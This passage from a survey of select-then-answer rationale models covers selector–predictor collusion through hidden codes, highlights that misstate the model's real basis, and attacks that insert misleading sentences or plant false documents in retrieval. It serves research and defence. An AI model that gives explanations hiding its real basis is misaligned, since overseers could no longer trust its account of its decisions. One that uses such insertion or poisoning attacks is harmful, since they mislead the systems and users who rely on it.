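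The 2016 penalty, by contrast, keeps falling as words are removed, until none are left. Paranjape and colleagues compared their bottleneck method with a milder version of this penalty, which no longer applies once the rationale is short enough. With a target of 20% on BoolQ, the milder penalty kept only 4% of sentences, while the bottleneck kept 22%.

The scores are weighted F1 × 100. In the last column, the predictor was trained on human rationales and received them at test time.

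| Dataset | Share kept | Full text | Selector trained on labels only | Selector also trained on human rationales for 25% of examples | Human rationales supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 20% | 89.5 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 91.8 |
| MultiRC | 25% | 66.8 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 76.6 |
| Movie Reviews | 40% | 91.0 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 97.0 |
| BoolQ | 20% | 65.6 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 85.9 |
| Evidence Inference | 20% | 52.1 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 71.7 |

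Models that learned to select evidence from labels alone scored 0.4 to 7.0 points below the full-text model. Adding human rationales for a quarter of the examples nearly closed the gap on FEVER and MultiRC, made little difference on Movie Reviews and Evidence Inference, and lowered the score on BoolQ. Paranjape and colleagues nonetheless count BoolQ among three datasets where the partly supervised model matches the full-text one.

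The last column is higher than the full-text column on every dataset, so dropping most of a text does not have to hurt. The loss comes from choosing badly. (The gaps on BoolQ and Evidence Inference are partly an artefact. Those documents were too long for BERT, so a keyword search first cut them down to one passage, and only 51.8% of the Evidence Inference passages contained the human evidence.)

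### An accurate predictor with an empty highlight

For some uses, it would be worth losing a few points of accuracy to know what an answer rests on, but a select-then-answer model shows only which words reached the predictor. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say why FRESH selected a particular rationale or how the predictor used it.

An error from Paranjape and colleagues' fact-checking experiments illustrates the second problem. The claim was that unforced labour is a reason for human trafficking, and the document gave forced labour as the most common purpose. The model answered that the document supports the claim. The researchers could see exactly what the predictor had read, but they still had to guess why it made the mistake. They think it probably treated "forced" and "unforced" as the same word.

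The first problem is worse, because the selector can make the decision itself and leave the predictor nothing to do but read it off. Suppose a selector can already tell good film reviews from bad ones, which is quite likely for a neural network that reads the full text. It keeps "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones:

| Review | Kept word | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scene after scene, the film is a delight | the | Positive |
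| After an hour, the plot is a mess | a | Negative |

The predictor soon learns that "the" means positive and "a" means negative. It is right whenever the selector is right, and it uses only the kept word. But the highlight doesn't explain the prediction, because both reviews contain both words. If someone changed "delight" to "disaster", the selector would switch to "a" and the prediction would become negative, even though the previously highlighted "the" would still be in the review.

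The cost function does not discourage this. With the earlier values of λ₁ and λ₂, keeping "the" adds 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0015. Keeping "delight" adds the same amount, and keeping "a delight" adds 0.0018. If all three lead to the right answer, training does not favor the real evidence, "delight", over "the", and it slightly favors either word over "a delight".

### Collusion between the parts

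Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call this failure degeneration, and they produced a case of it in practice. The selector and the predictor share one goal, so training can lead them to a private code. To improve the selections, the researchers built a selector that predicts the label from the full text and then uses that prediction to pick words. This also makes a code easier to form, because the selector already has a predicted label to pass on.

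They tested it on sentences about the appearance of beers, where the model had to predict whether the opinion was positive. For each method, they also trained a separate network to predict the label from the words that method had not selected.

| Selection method | Accuracy from kept words | Accuracy from words left out |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| 2016 design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
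| Selector that predicts the label first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same selector with a penalty on what it leaves out | 85.3% | 73.6% |

A model with the full text scored 87.1%, and the selector that predicted the label first almost matched it. Yet much of the evidence was still in the text this selector discarded, since those words predicted the label better than the words left out by a random selection. The words it kept must have conveyed the label largely by other means, so its accuracy alone does not show that it found all the evidence.

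The remedy is the penalty in the last row. A third network tries to predict the label from the discarded words, and the selector's loss includes the term:

L_gap = max(L_kept − L_left + h, 0)

L_kept is the predictor's loss, L_left is the third network's loss, and h is the gap the developer wants between them. Suppose h is 0.5 and the predictor's loss is 0.10. If the selector keeps only "the", the third network can read "delight" and its loss might be 0.15, which gives a penalty of 0.45. If the selector keeps "delight", the third network has to guess between two labels, its loss rises to 0.69, and the penalty drops to zero.

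With this penalty, the selector left out less evidence and lost only 1.7 points of accuracy. On full beer reviews, when the selector kept 10% of the words, the share of kept words that matched the human annotations rose from 68.4% to 85.7%. However, the discarded words still predicted the label 73.6% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. The penalty also applies only to what is missing, so a selector could keep the evidence and add a code to it. Because the penalty discourages leaving out anything useful, a selector may also keep words that merely tend to accompany a label. In one example, the task was to identify how "software" and "company" are related in a sentence about working for a software company to pay off college loans, and the selector kept "loans" as well.

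### Detecting a label hidden in the selection

FRESH removes the main way a selector and predictor could develop a private code, because the predictor's errors never influence the selector. The selector may still leak the label through the positions of the words it highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested for this by training another network to guess a model's decision from the mask alone, without any of the words. If the highlighted words carry all the information, their positions should help little.

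| Dataset | Chance | 2016 design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 50.0% | 69.1% | 54.2% |
| SST | 50.0% | 59.7% | 52.2% |
| Elec product reviews | 50.0% | 60.8% | 58.4% |
| AG News | 25.0% | 41.4% | 35.4% |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3% | 33.5% | 38.9% |

The positions usually helped, but as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, this doesn't prove that the predictors used them. The positions could also be informative for ordinary reasons. For example, if reviewers tend to put complaints near the end, highlights that only mark the evidence in negative reviews will sit there too. FRESH gives a rough idea of how much leakage occurs without joint training. Compared with FRESH, the 69.1% on IMDB looks suspicious, but the difference on Elec is too small to mean much.

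They ran a similar test with counts of commas, dashes, capital letters and so on in the highlighted text. These counts generally predicted the model's decision slightly better than the same counts for the full text. On AG News, for example, accuracy rose from 41.4% to 46.8% for the 2016 design and to 43.3% for FRESH. Selection seems to concentrate some information in features that readers are unlikely to check.

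Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, also conclude that training the selector and predictor together lets the selection encode the prediction. They detect this with EVAL-X, a separate predictor that learns to estimate the label from any subset of the input. EVAL-X is trained on "the" alone from both positive and negative reviews, so when given only that word it assigns each label a probability of about 50%, even if the jointly trained predictor has learned to treat the word as a code for the correct label.

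The same idea can also prevent the problem. In REAL-X, the selector trains against a similar predictor, so it gains nothing from using a code. But that predictor is a single network that has to give sensible estimates for an enormous number of subsets, most of them meaningless fragments. If its estimates are poor, a real clue may look worthless or a code may look informative. Even an accurate predictor will rate spurious cues as informative if they predict the label in the data.

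### Cues in the data and cues that selection creates

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show in *Invariant Rationalization* why selectors are prone to picking spurious cues. Most selectors are trained to find the words that best predict the label. In a beer review, praise for the palate or for the beer overall can predict a high smell score as well as the sentence about smell does, and in that case training doesn't favour the sentence about smell. Lei and colleagues had avoided this problem only by picking reviews in which the ratings for different aspects diverged.

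Chang and colleagues propose to solve this by comparing groups of data, such as different brands of beer. In their worked example, 50% of the smell descriptions are favourable in one group and 60% in the other. The table shows the probability of a high smell score given a favourable sentence of each kind.

| Favourable sentence about | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.900 | 0.900 |
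| Overall verdict | 0.900 | 0.926 |
| Palate | 0.900 | 0.912 |

Only the sentence about smell predicts the score equally well in both groups, because only the smell determines the score. The model has two predictors that receive the same rationale, and one of them also receives the brand. Training penalizes the selector if knowing the brand improves the prediction, which pushes it towards evidence that relates to the score in the same way for every brand.

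They report that this removed known spurious cues better than earlier methods and brought rationales closer to human judgement. But someone has to divide the data into suitable groups first. If smell and palate are equally related in every group, comparing the groups doesn't help. The differences can also be small. Separating 0.926 from 0.900 by two standard errors takes over 900 reviews with a favourable verdict from each group, and separating 0.912 from 0.900 takes nearly 5,000.

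Removing every spurious cue from the data would not be enough either. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that selection can create a correlation that the original data did not contain. Suppose "the" occurs in all of 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so it does not predict the label. Early in training, the selector happens to keep it in 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones. The predictor receives only the selected words, so 60% of the rationales it receives with "the" are positive. Once the predictor has learned this correlation, the selector can reduce the loss by keeping "the" in more positive reviews and fewer negative ones. A code between the selector and predictor can therefore begin by accident, as a kind of sampling bias.

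Liu and colleagues look for such correlations by attacking the predictor, then train it not to rely on the ones they find. They report significantly better results than recent select-then-answer methods on six text datasets and two graph datasets. The method targets correlations that selection introduces, and it gives no obvious protection against cues already in the data, such as the link between palate and smell.

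### What people take a highlight to mean

Even a highlight that contains no hidden code for the answer and no spurious cue can mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who see a highlight attribute a purpose to the system. They may assume that it summarised the text before deciding, or that it decided first and then picked words to justify the decision, but select-then-answer models are not guaranteed to do either.

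Their example is the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose films about Iran happened to get bad reviews in the training data. The selector could then classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but pass on only "disappointed", which leads the predictor to classify it as negative too. A developer looking for the cause of the error would see a sensible highlight that leaves out "Iran", and would conclude that the model gave too much weight to a mild complaint.

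Human rationales could make this more likely. Annotators would mark "disappointed" and not "Iran", so a selector trained to match them learns to highlight the word people would accept, whatever its own decision was based on. EVAL-X would not detect the problem, because "disappointed" does suggest a negative review. The explanation would still be wrong about the system as a whole, even though the highlight is plausible and the predictor used nothing else.

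Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order, predict-select-verify. A model that reads the full text answers first, a selector picks words as evidence for that answer, and the system then verifies the selection. People can only read the highlight as what it is, evidence for a decision already made. The design keeps the original model's accuracy, since that model supplies the answer. Unlike selecting first, it does not guarantee that the rest of the text played no part. Many selections could support the same answer, so the designer still has to decide which to show. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest highlights that explain why the model chose one label over a particular alternative.

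Other researchers have dropped the restriction to selected evidence, mainly to get better predictions. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021) presents AT-BMC, a model that predicts a label from the full text and passes that label to a component that marks the rationale. This component learns from human highlights, so it can show which words a person would probably cite for the label, but nothing ensures that the prediction depended on those words.

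### Language models that extract passages first

Sun notes that by 2026, highlights typically come from methods that researchers apply after a model has answered, because these need no retraining. Selecting evidence first is still common because long documents contain a lot of irrelevant text. Developers often have a search program or a smaller model pick out passages before a large language model answers.

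Small select-then-answer models can still do well on narrow tasks. Liu and colleagues report results comparable to or better than those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. But Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a small model from 2024, so the comparison gives little idea of how the method would fare against current models.

Language models also lose accuracy when they answer from selected evidence alone. On HotpotQA, they gave worse answers from the selected spans in Li, Shi and colleagues' experiment, and from the retrieved chunks in Xia's, than from the full text. They gave better answers from Xia's annotated evidence than from the full text, so the loss came from poor selection, as in Paranjape and colleagues' experiments.

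Collusion should be less of a danger when the answering model is frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed. A frozen model can't learn a code, so it will interpret "the" as it always has. The risk returns if developers train the selector and the answering model together. Even with a frozen model, a selector trained on whether the final answer is right could learn to pick passages that push the model towards an answer without being good evidence for it.

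The problem with "Iran" and "disappointed" also remains. A neural selector may work out an answer, then pass on a passage that supports it and leave out one that doesn't. A single model that quotes passages before answering, or marks its own evidence as in *HoT*, may be close to an answer before it quotes anything. Keyword search is better in this one respect, because the words a passage shares with the question are a complete, if shallow, explanation of why it was picked.

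Large language models also weaken the original guarantee, because they may still answer from what they already know when the rest of the text is removed. This mattered less for a beer-review classifier. Xia's models could answer some HotpotQA questions without any text, so a model may select the correct passage and answer correctly without using it. A developer can check this by changing the relevant fact in the passage, such as a director's name. If the answer doesn't change, it probably came from the model's memory.

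## Inserting misleading text to test evidence-selecting models

A select-then-answer model may also be harder to mislead than a full-text model, because its predictor sees only the rationale. If someone adds a misleading sentence to a text, the selector might drop it, and the predictor would then answer as if the text had not changed.

But the selector still processes the whole text, and the added sentence may look more like evidence than anything else in it. If the selector keeps that sentence, the predictor may do worse than a full-text model, because it receives less of the surrounding text that could counter the misleading sentence.

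### Adding one sentence to each test text

In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Howard Chen and colleagues tested this idea by adding one sentence to the beginning or end of each test text without changing the right answer. These sentences appeared only at test time, unlike the punctuation cue that Herrewijnen and colleagues planted.

Some of the sentences were strings of random words, and some came from unrelated Wikipedia articles. These cost every model, including the full-text one, only about one or two points. The third kind was designed to mislead:

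| Dataset | Task | Example of a misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Check the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married" | "Jason Bourne was unmarried." |
| MultiRC | Judge an answer about what Jenny and her friends enjoyed at the beach | "Jesse and her foe enjoy the moon when they walked to the sand." |
| SQuAD | Find the phrase in a passage that says where Super Bowl 50 took place | "The Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago." |
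| Beer reviews | Decide whether the writer liked the beer's appearance | "The tea looks horrible." (in a positive review) |
| Hotel reviews | Decide whether the writer found the hotel clean | "My car is very filthy." (in a positive review) |

For the first three datasets, the inserted sentences reuse the wording of the question but change the names and other key words. A careful reader would ignore most of these sentences, but they may distract a model that looks for words from the question.

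Chen and colleagues took three measurements. The drop is the model's score on the original texts minus its score on the attacked ones. The second measures how much the rationale overlaps with the gold evidence, which for SQuAD is simply the sentence that contains the answer. The third is the capture rate:

capture rate = inserted words that the selector keeps / all inserted words

For selectors that choose whole sentences, this is either 0 or 1 for each text. An ideal selector would have an average of 0.

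### A smaller drop can still mean a lower score

The table gives scores before and after the misleading sentence is inserted, averaged over the two positions. The bottleneck model is the one Paranjape and colleagues designed. SPECTRA also selects evidence first, but computes a single best selection within a fixed budget instead of sampling masks. All three models are based on BERT. Scores are accuracy, except for SQuAD, which uses F1.

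| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | Bottleneck | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 40% | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 70% | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer reviews | 10% | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 15% | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models that select evidence are generally more robust on four of the five datasets. This is true if robustness is measured by how far scores drop under attack. On SQuAD, for example, the bottleneck model lost 20.6 points and the full-text model lost 28.1. But the bottleneck model started so much lower that it still scored worse under attack, 56.5 against 59.1.

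The drop alone is a poor measure of robustness, because a model that always gave the most common answer on MultiRC would score 54.8 and have a drop of zero. Under attack, the bottleneck model scores clearly higher on FEVER and the beer reviews, about the same on MultiRC, and lower on the other two.

Whether the trade is worthwhile also depends on how often attacks happen. If a share r of the texts contains a misleading sentence, the expected accuracy on FEVER is:

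full text: 90.7 − 12.8r

bottleneck: 87.8 − 5.2r

The two are equal when r is 2.9/7.6, or about 0.38. So the bottleneck model gives more right answers overall only if more than 38% of the texts contain an attack. On MultiRC the figure is about 90%. Beer reviews are the one clear success, since there the bottleneck model gave up nothing on ordinary texts. (The full-text model's 59.5 under attack is lower than the 68.9 it would have got by giving every review the same label.)

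### Why the hotel selector failed

On hotel reviews, selecting evidence first made the model much easier to mislead. To find out why, Chen and colleagues inserted "My car is" followed by different adjectives and recorded how often the selector kept the adjective. It kept "dirty" or "clean" 98.5% of the time and "old" or "new" 50% of the time. A selector trained on beer reviews kept "horrible" or "fabulous" after "The tea is" only 20.5% of the time.

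The hotel model's task is to judge cleanliness, so it learned to look for words like "dirty." It apparently matched the adjective without taking into account what was dirty. Selection may then have made the problem worse by separating the adjective from its subject. A full-text model can use "my car" to discount the sentence, but a predictor that receives only "dirty" has no information about what the word describes.

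A low capture rate can hide this problem. A selector that keeps only "dirty" from "My car is dirty" has captured just one word in four, but that word is enough to change the answer. The bottleneck model's average capture rate on hotel reviews was only 18.4%.

Adjectives related to the task don't always cause such a failure. When the researchers added "The carpet looks really ugly" (or "beautiful") to the beer reviews, the bottleneck model fell from 93.8 to 83.1. That is a bigger drop than usual, but the full-text model fell to 61.6. One possible explanation, which the researchers didn't test, is that hotel reviews describe cleanliness in so few words that the selector learned to rely on a few adjectives, while beer reviews describe appearance in more varied ways.

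### The start of the passage and the size of the quota

On SQuAD, the bottleneck model's score fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the misleading sentence came last, but to 40.9 when it came first. On FEVER and MultiRC, selectors also picked the misleading sentence more often when it was near the beginning. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models learned where evidence usually appears in the training data.

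The 56.5 in the table is the average score across the two positions. An attacker who knew about this weakness would choose the first position, so 40.9 is a better guide to how the model would do against them.

Selectors also have difficulty protecting against misleading text on SQuAD because they keep 70% of the sentences. In a passage of six sentences, including the misleading one, the selector keeps four and can drop only two. It must keep four even if only one contains the answer, and a sentence that resembles the question is likely to be one of them. The bottleneck model's overlap with the gold evidence barely changed under attack, from 86.2 to 84.9, so the selector was still finding the answer, but it also passed on the misleading sentence.

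### Do human highlights make the selector easier to fool?

The researchers also trained the bottleneck model to match the gold evidence:

| Bottleneck model | FEVER | MultiRC | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers only | 87.8 → 82.6 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 77.1 → 56.5 |
| Also trained on gold evidence | 90.2 → 81.4 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
| Drop without and with gold evidence | 5.2 and 8.8 | 1.8 and 5.0 | 20.6 and 30.0 |

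The drop is larger on every dataset for models trained with gold evidence, mainly because they started with higher scores. Under attack, they score almost the same as models trained without it. Chen and colleagues nevertheless treat the larger drop as a sign that such training can harm robustness. Training with gold evidence improves answers on ordinary texts and lowers scores on attacked ones by at most 1.2 points.

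Even that small loss on FEVER is uncertain. In a separate breakdown, with the misleading sentence always at the start, the model trained on gold evidence scored higher under attack:

| What the selector kept | Answers only: share of texts | Answers only: accuracy | With gold evidence: share of texts | With gold evidence: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold evidence, no attack | 32% | 91.1% | 11% | 92.4% |
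| Both | 34% | 83.3% | 77% | 85.5% |
| Attack, no gold evidence | 22% | 73.6% | 12% | 74.1% |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7% | under 1% | 68.0% |
| All texts | 100% | 83.0% | 100% | 84.9% |

With human highlights, the selector kept the real evidence in 88% of texts, up from 66%, but the capture rate also rose, from 56% to 88%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Both rates probably rose because annotators mark sentences that bear on the claim, so a selector that copies them learns to keep whatever resembles the claim, including the attack text that imitates it.

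### Training a selector to reject text

A selector that fails because it has never seen irrelevant text should improve if it is trained on examples of such text. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalised the selector for choosing them. On FEVER, this raised the bottleneck model's score under attack from 82.6 to 87.0 and barely changed its score on ordinary texts. The share of texts in which the selector chose the misleading sentence fell from 56% to 9%.

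Random Wikipedia sentences helped, which is surprising because they look nothing like the misleading ones. The selector may have learned to detect sentences that don't fit the surrounding text, though this wouldn't help it reject a false sentence that matches the passage well.

The same training helped a full-text model much less, raising its score under attack from 77.1 to 78.7. That model learned to mark the evidence but still used the whole text to answer. Recognising irrelevant text seems to be more useful when the model then removes it.

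In *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) used training examples that contained the attack. The attack turns the question into a similar but false statement and inserts it at a random position. For the claim "FC Bayern Munich was founded in 2000", it added "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne was founded in 1998". The table shows BERT's scores on attacked texts. Human highlights were not available for SQuAD.

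| Model and training | MultiRC | FEVER | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, ordinary training | 62.6 | 78.9 | 62.8 |
| Full text, attacked examples added | 61.6 | 84.8 | 80.4 |
| Selector trained to reject attack words | 66.2 | 87.7 | 83.1 |
| Selector trained on human highlights only | 64.4 | 76.7 | – |
| Selector trained on attacked examples and human highlights | 69.4 | 87.5 | – |

Zhang and colleagues report that selectors trained to reject attack words improve scores by about ten points. Most of that gain comes from seeing attacks in training. Averaged over the three datasets and two models (BERT and RoBERTa), adding attacked examples to a full-text model's training raised its score by 8.0 points, and the selector added another 2.4. The selector beat the full-text model trained on attacks in all six comparisons, but it also had more information, because its training data marked which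 words belonged to the attack.

Giving the full-text model ten attacked copies of each training example did not close the gap. It helped BERT on MultiRC but generally made little difference or lowered performance elsewhere.

These selectors are not much use as explanations. They kept more than 95% of the words that weren't part of the attack, so the "rationale" is nearly the whole text with one sentence missing. It shows a reader what the model ignored but very little about why it gave its answer. Adding human highlights reduced the selections to between 14% and 24% of the non-attack words, with mixed effects on accuracy.

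Human highlights alone did not stop the selector from passing attack text to the predictor. With BERT on MultiRC, the selector kept 87.5% of the attack words but only 8.2% of the other words.

### A stable answer with a changed highlight

Chen and colleagues propose using attacks of this kind to judge rationales, because the attacks test how much the selected evidence matters to the decision. That is reasonable when a bad selection leads to a bad answer, but a model can also select bad evidence and still answer correctly.

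*Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* inserts short strings of words into a text to try to change what a model highlights without changing its prediction. When "yet coincidentally first as given" was inserted into a beer review, one model still gave the right answer, but its highlights no longer made sense. Across five models and five datasets, the highlights tended to shift towards punctuation, filler words or the inserted strings. Neither using BERT nor training on human highlights prevented this, and both generally made the models' highlights easier to disturb.

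A correct answer under attack therefore doesn't guarantee that the highlight shows good evidence. Some of the original evidence may have stayed in the selection, or the predictor may have used a private code of the kind Yu and colleagues found.

### Stronger attacks and new domains

Inserting sentences is a favourable test for evidence-selecting models. Chen and colleagues chose attacks that add text because a selector can defend only by ignoring text. If someone instead changed the date in the passage that contains the answer, even a perfect selector would pass the false date to the predictor. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that their method would need substantial changes to handle attacks that remove or replace words.

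An attacker could also adapt to the selector. The misleading sentences came from fixed rules that didn't depend on which words a particular model tends to keep. Someone who could test the hotel model repeatedly would soon discover that it tends to keep the word "dirty". An attacker with access to a model's weights could use its gradients to search for damaging words directly. Chen and colleagues left out such attacks because they would probably break all the models.

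If a selector learns to reject one kind of attack, that is only limited evidence that it will reject another. Zhang and colleagues trained selectors on automatically written attacks, and these selectors kept at most 6% of the attack words on FEVER and MultiRC. On SQuAD, where people had corrected and approved the test attacks, the selectors kept 27.8% with BERT and 16.1% with RoBERTa. Those attacks were still of the same basic type as the training attacks, so an unfamiliar attack could be much harder to reject.

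These experiments also don't show how a selector would handle ordinary domain shift. An attacked beer review is still a beer review, with all its original evidence. A restaurant review may contain nothing to reject, but the selector has to recognise evidence expressed in words it rarely saw in training. A selector that is very good at dropping sentences about tea could still miss a complaint about cold soup.

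### Distracting text and large language models

Large language models often answer from search results, earlier messages and the output of other programs, much of which is irrelevant. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distracting text to eleven benchmarks covering question answering from documents, reasoning, behaviour and tool use. The text was a random document, an unrelated conversation, or a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

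The last kind usually lowered scores the most. On MultihopRAG, whose questions require several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0 to 33.0. Its overall score fell 38%, from 77.8 to 48.0. The largest loss the paper reports is 81%, for a small DeepSeek model, but that partly reflects the choice of average. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which weights very low scores heavily, and this model fell from 10.2 to 0.8 on one tool-use test. Its ordinary average fell 45%. All these models are from 2025, so newer ones may lose less.

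The researchers then tried several remedies. One was a reward for identifying helpful evidence. During reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training favours those that earn a reward, the model had to copy or paraphrase the helpful information between tags. Another model checked it against the correct evidence. These are the overall scores with the passage written to resemble the question:

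| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Special prompt | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reward for the right answer | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reward for the answer and the evidence | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Rewarding the evidence added about two points for each model. As in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the two smaller models gained much more from training on distracting text in the first place. (The paper's most striking result, a 55% improvement for Qwen3-4B with random documents, looks like a mistake. It depends on an average of 55.5, but the harmonic mean of the eleven published scores is 44.6.)

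Asking a language model to clean up the text beforehand did not noticeably help. Lee and colleagues found that such methods removed only part of the noise and sometimes threw away information the task required. A language model that selects evidence can also be distracted.

*Ext2Gen* (Song, Choi and Kim, 2025) trained a model to write out the relevant sentences before its answer. Each training question came with one relevant passage and up to 25 irrelevant ones. With noisy search results, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's responses containing the right answer rose from 34.1% to between 46.3% and 48.1%, depending on the version. However, training favoured responses based only on their answers, without checking the extracted sentences. The gain can't be credited to better evidence without a comparison to the same model trained in the same way to answer directly.

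Models trained by either method can still read the whole text when they answer, as can models that use *SelfElicit*, the highlighting method by Liu and colleagues. They therefore lack the protection that a select-then-answer model gets from showing its predictor only the selected text.

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why that may matter. Adding "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the model's raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1. The attention heads that retrieve answers from the text barely responded to such irrelevant sentences, but the right answer's score still fell. Part of the drop came through other heads, which shifted some of their attention from the question to the irrelevant text and contributed less to the right answer.

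The researchers blocked about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the added context. Across four tasks and four models, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distraction. So a model can find the right evidence and still be less accurate because of the irrelevant text around it. Deleting that text would avoid the problem completely, but only if the selector doesn't also delete something useful. The models had around 7 billion parameters, and the distracting text was not adversarial.

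### When the evidence itself is false

Selecting evidence is harder when someone plants false documents where a search program will find them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested models including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on health questions, giving them a single document with each question. Their answers were correct most often when the document was helpful and least often when it was deliberately false. If a selector keeps only the false document, it discards any evidence that might have contradicted that document.

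Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Free RAG*, report that written reasons for choosing passages made their system 4.4 times more robust to planted text. A language model writes the reasons, the system picks passages that match them, and a second language model uses the same reasons to filter out suspicious passages. The first model never saw deliberately planted text in training, and Saxena and colleagues attribute most of the protection against it to the second model, so the result is better evidence for checking passages after selection than for selection alone.

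Another approach is to choose documents by reliability. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses signals such as a document's search rank and proves that its selection resists a limited amount of corruption under certain assumptions. Such a proof covers every attack that meets the assumptions, not only the sentences inserted in a particular test.

Choosing carefully among the retrieved documents does not help if they all repeat the same false claim. *Socrates-RAG* (2026) considers an attacker who plants many copies of a false claim, so that searching again with the same question may only return more copies. The proposed system instead searches for independent evidence about the assumptions behind the claim, and gives no answer if it finds none.

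## Testing whether a highlight shows what the model used

Misleading text mostly tests a model's answers. To test a highlight, researchers need to know which words the model used, and they can't simply look that up in a large neural network. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) gives this as the reason faithfulness is hard to evaluate. Researchers have two main ways around the problem. They can remove the highlighted words and see whether the answer changes, or train a model to rely on a particular word and see whether the highlight includes it.

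### What a gap does to a model

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both depend on deleting words, which often leaves text unlike anything in the training data. Deleting "delight" from "The film was a delight from start to finish", for example, leaves "The film was a from start to finish". If the model then changes its answer, the cause may be the missing evidence or the broken grammar.

Replacing the word with a placeholder keeps the shape of the sentence but causes trouble of its own. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, imagine a BERT model that has learned the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. When a researcher replaces a word to test its importance, the model sees only the placeholder, whatever the word was. The placeholder was not in the dictionary, so the model's response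 to it depends largely on things like its random starting weights. Suppose two training runs differ only in those weights:

| | Probability of "positive" for "delightful" | Probability of "positive" for the placeholder | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Second run | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Both models give "delightful" the same probability, but the word looks essential to the first model and almost irrelevant to the second.

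A common objection to deletion tests is that nobody can tell whether the missing information or the strange input caused a drop in confidence. Hase, Xie and Bansal think a stronger argument is needed because, for a particular trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the prediction to change. They object instead that people take a highlight to show what the model learned from its data, so a score that depends on random starting weights misleads them even if it describes the model's behaviour accurately.

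Hase and colleagues' remedy is to include texts with missing words in the training data. For each training text, they added a copy with the same label that kept a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and the models handled texts with missing words much better. This helps only developers who can retrain their model, and the scores then describe the retrained version. EVAL-X also learns from incomplete texts, but it is a separate model, so Hase and colleagues doubt that its scores reflect the model that did the task.

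They also had programs search for the words that score best on the two formulas. Their own search procedure was the only method that consistently beat random search, which tries highlights at random and keeps the best. Established methods such as LIME and integrated gradients did not. But if a program picks a highlight because it scores well on a deletion test, that score is no longer independent evidence that the highlight is faithful.

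### Planting a cause and looking for it

Different highlighting methods can contradict each other about a single prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a BERT sentiment model classifies a sentence containing the word "eastwood". One method ranks that word as the most important, two rank it as the least important, and a fourth ranks it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the model relies on names to predict sentiment could not tell from these rankings whether it does.

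To find out which methods to believe, Bastings and colleagues built models whose reasons they knew:

1. They invented tokens that occur nowhere in a dataset, inserted them into copies of some of the texts, and set the labels of those copies by a rule about the tokens.
2. They trained one model on the original texts plus these copies, and another on the original texts alone.
3. They tested both models on new texts that all followed the rule. The models trained with the copies scored at least 99.7%, and the others scored 50%, so only the rule could explain the difference.
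4. They checked whether each highlighting method ranked the invented tokens at the top.

Suppose the tokens are "blick" and "dax", and a review counts as positive when "blick" comes first, so "A blick dull and lifeless dax film" is positive. If a method gives "blick" a score of 0.9, "lifeless" 0.5, "dull" 0.4 and "dax" 0.3, its top two words include one of the two tokens, so its precision is 0.5. A developer would have to read down to the fourth-ranked word to find both.

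The researchers tried three kinds of rule on each of three datasets. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the nine combinations, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text word by word. For integrated gradients and LIME, it shows one of the better settings.

| Highlighting method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
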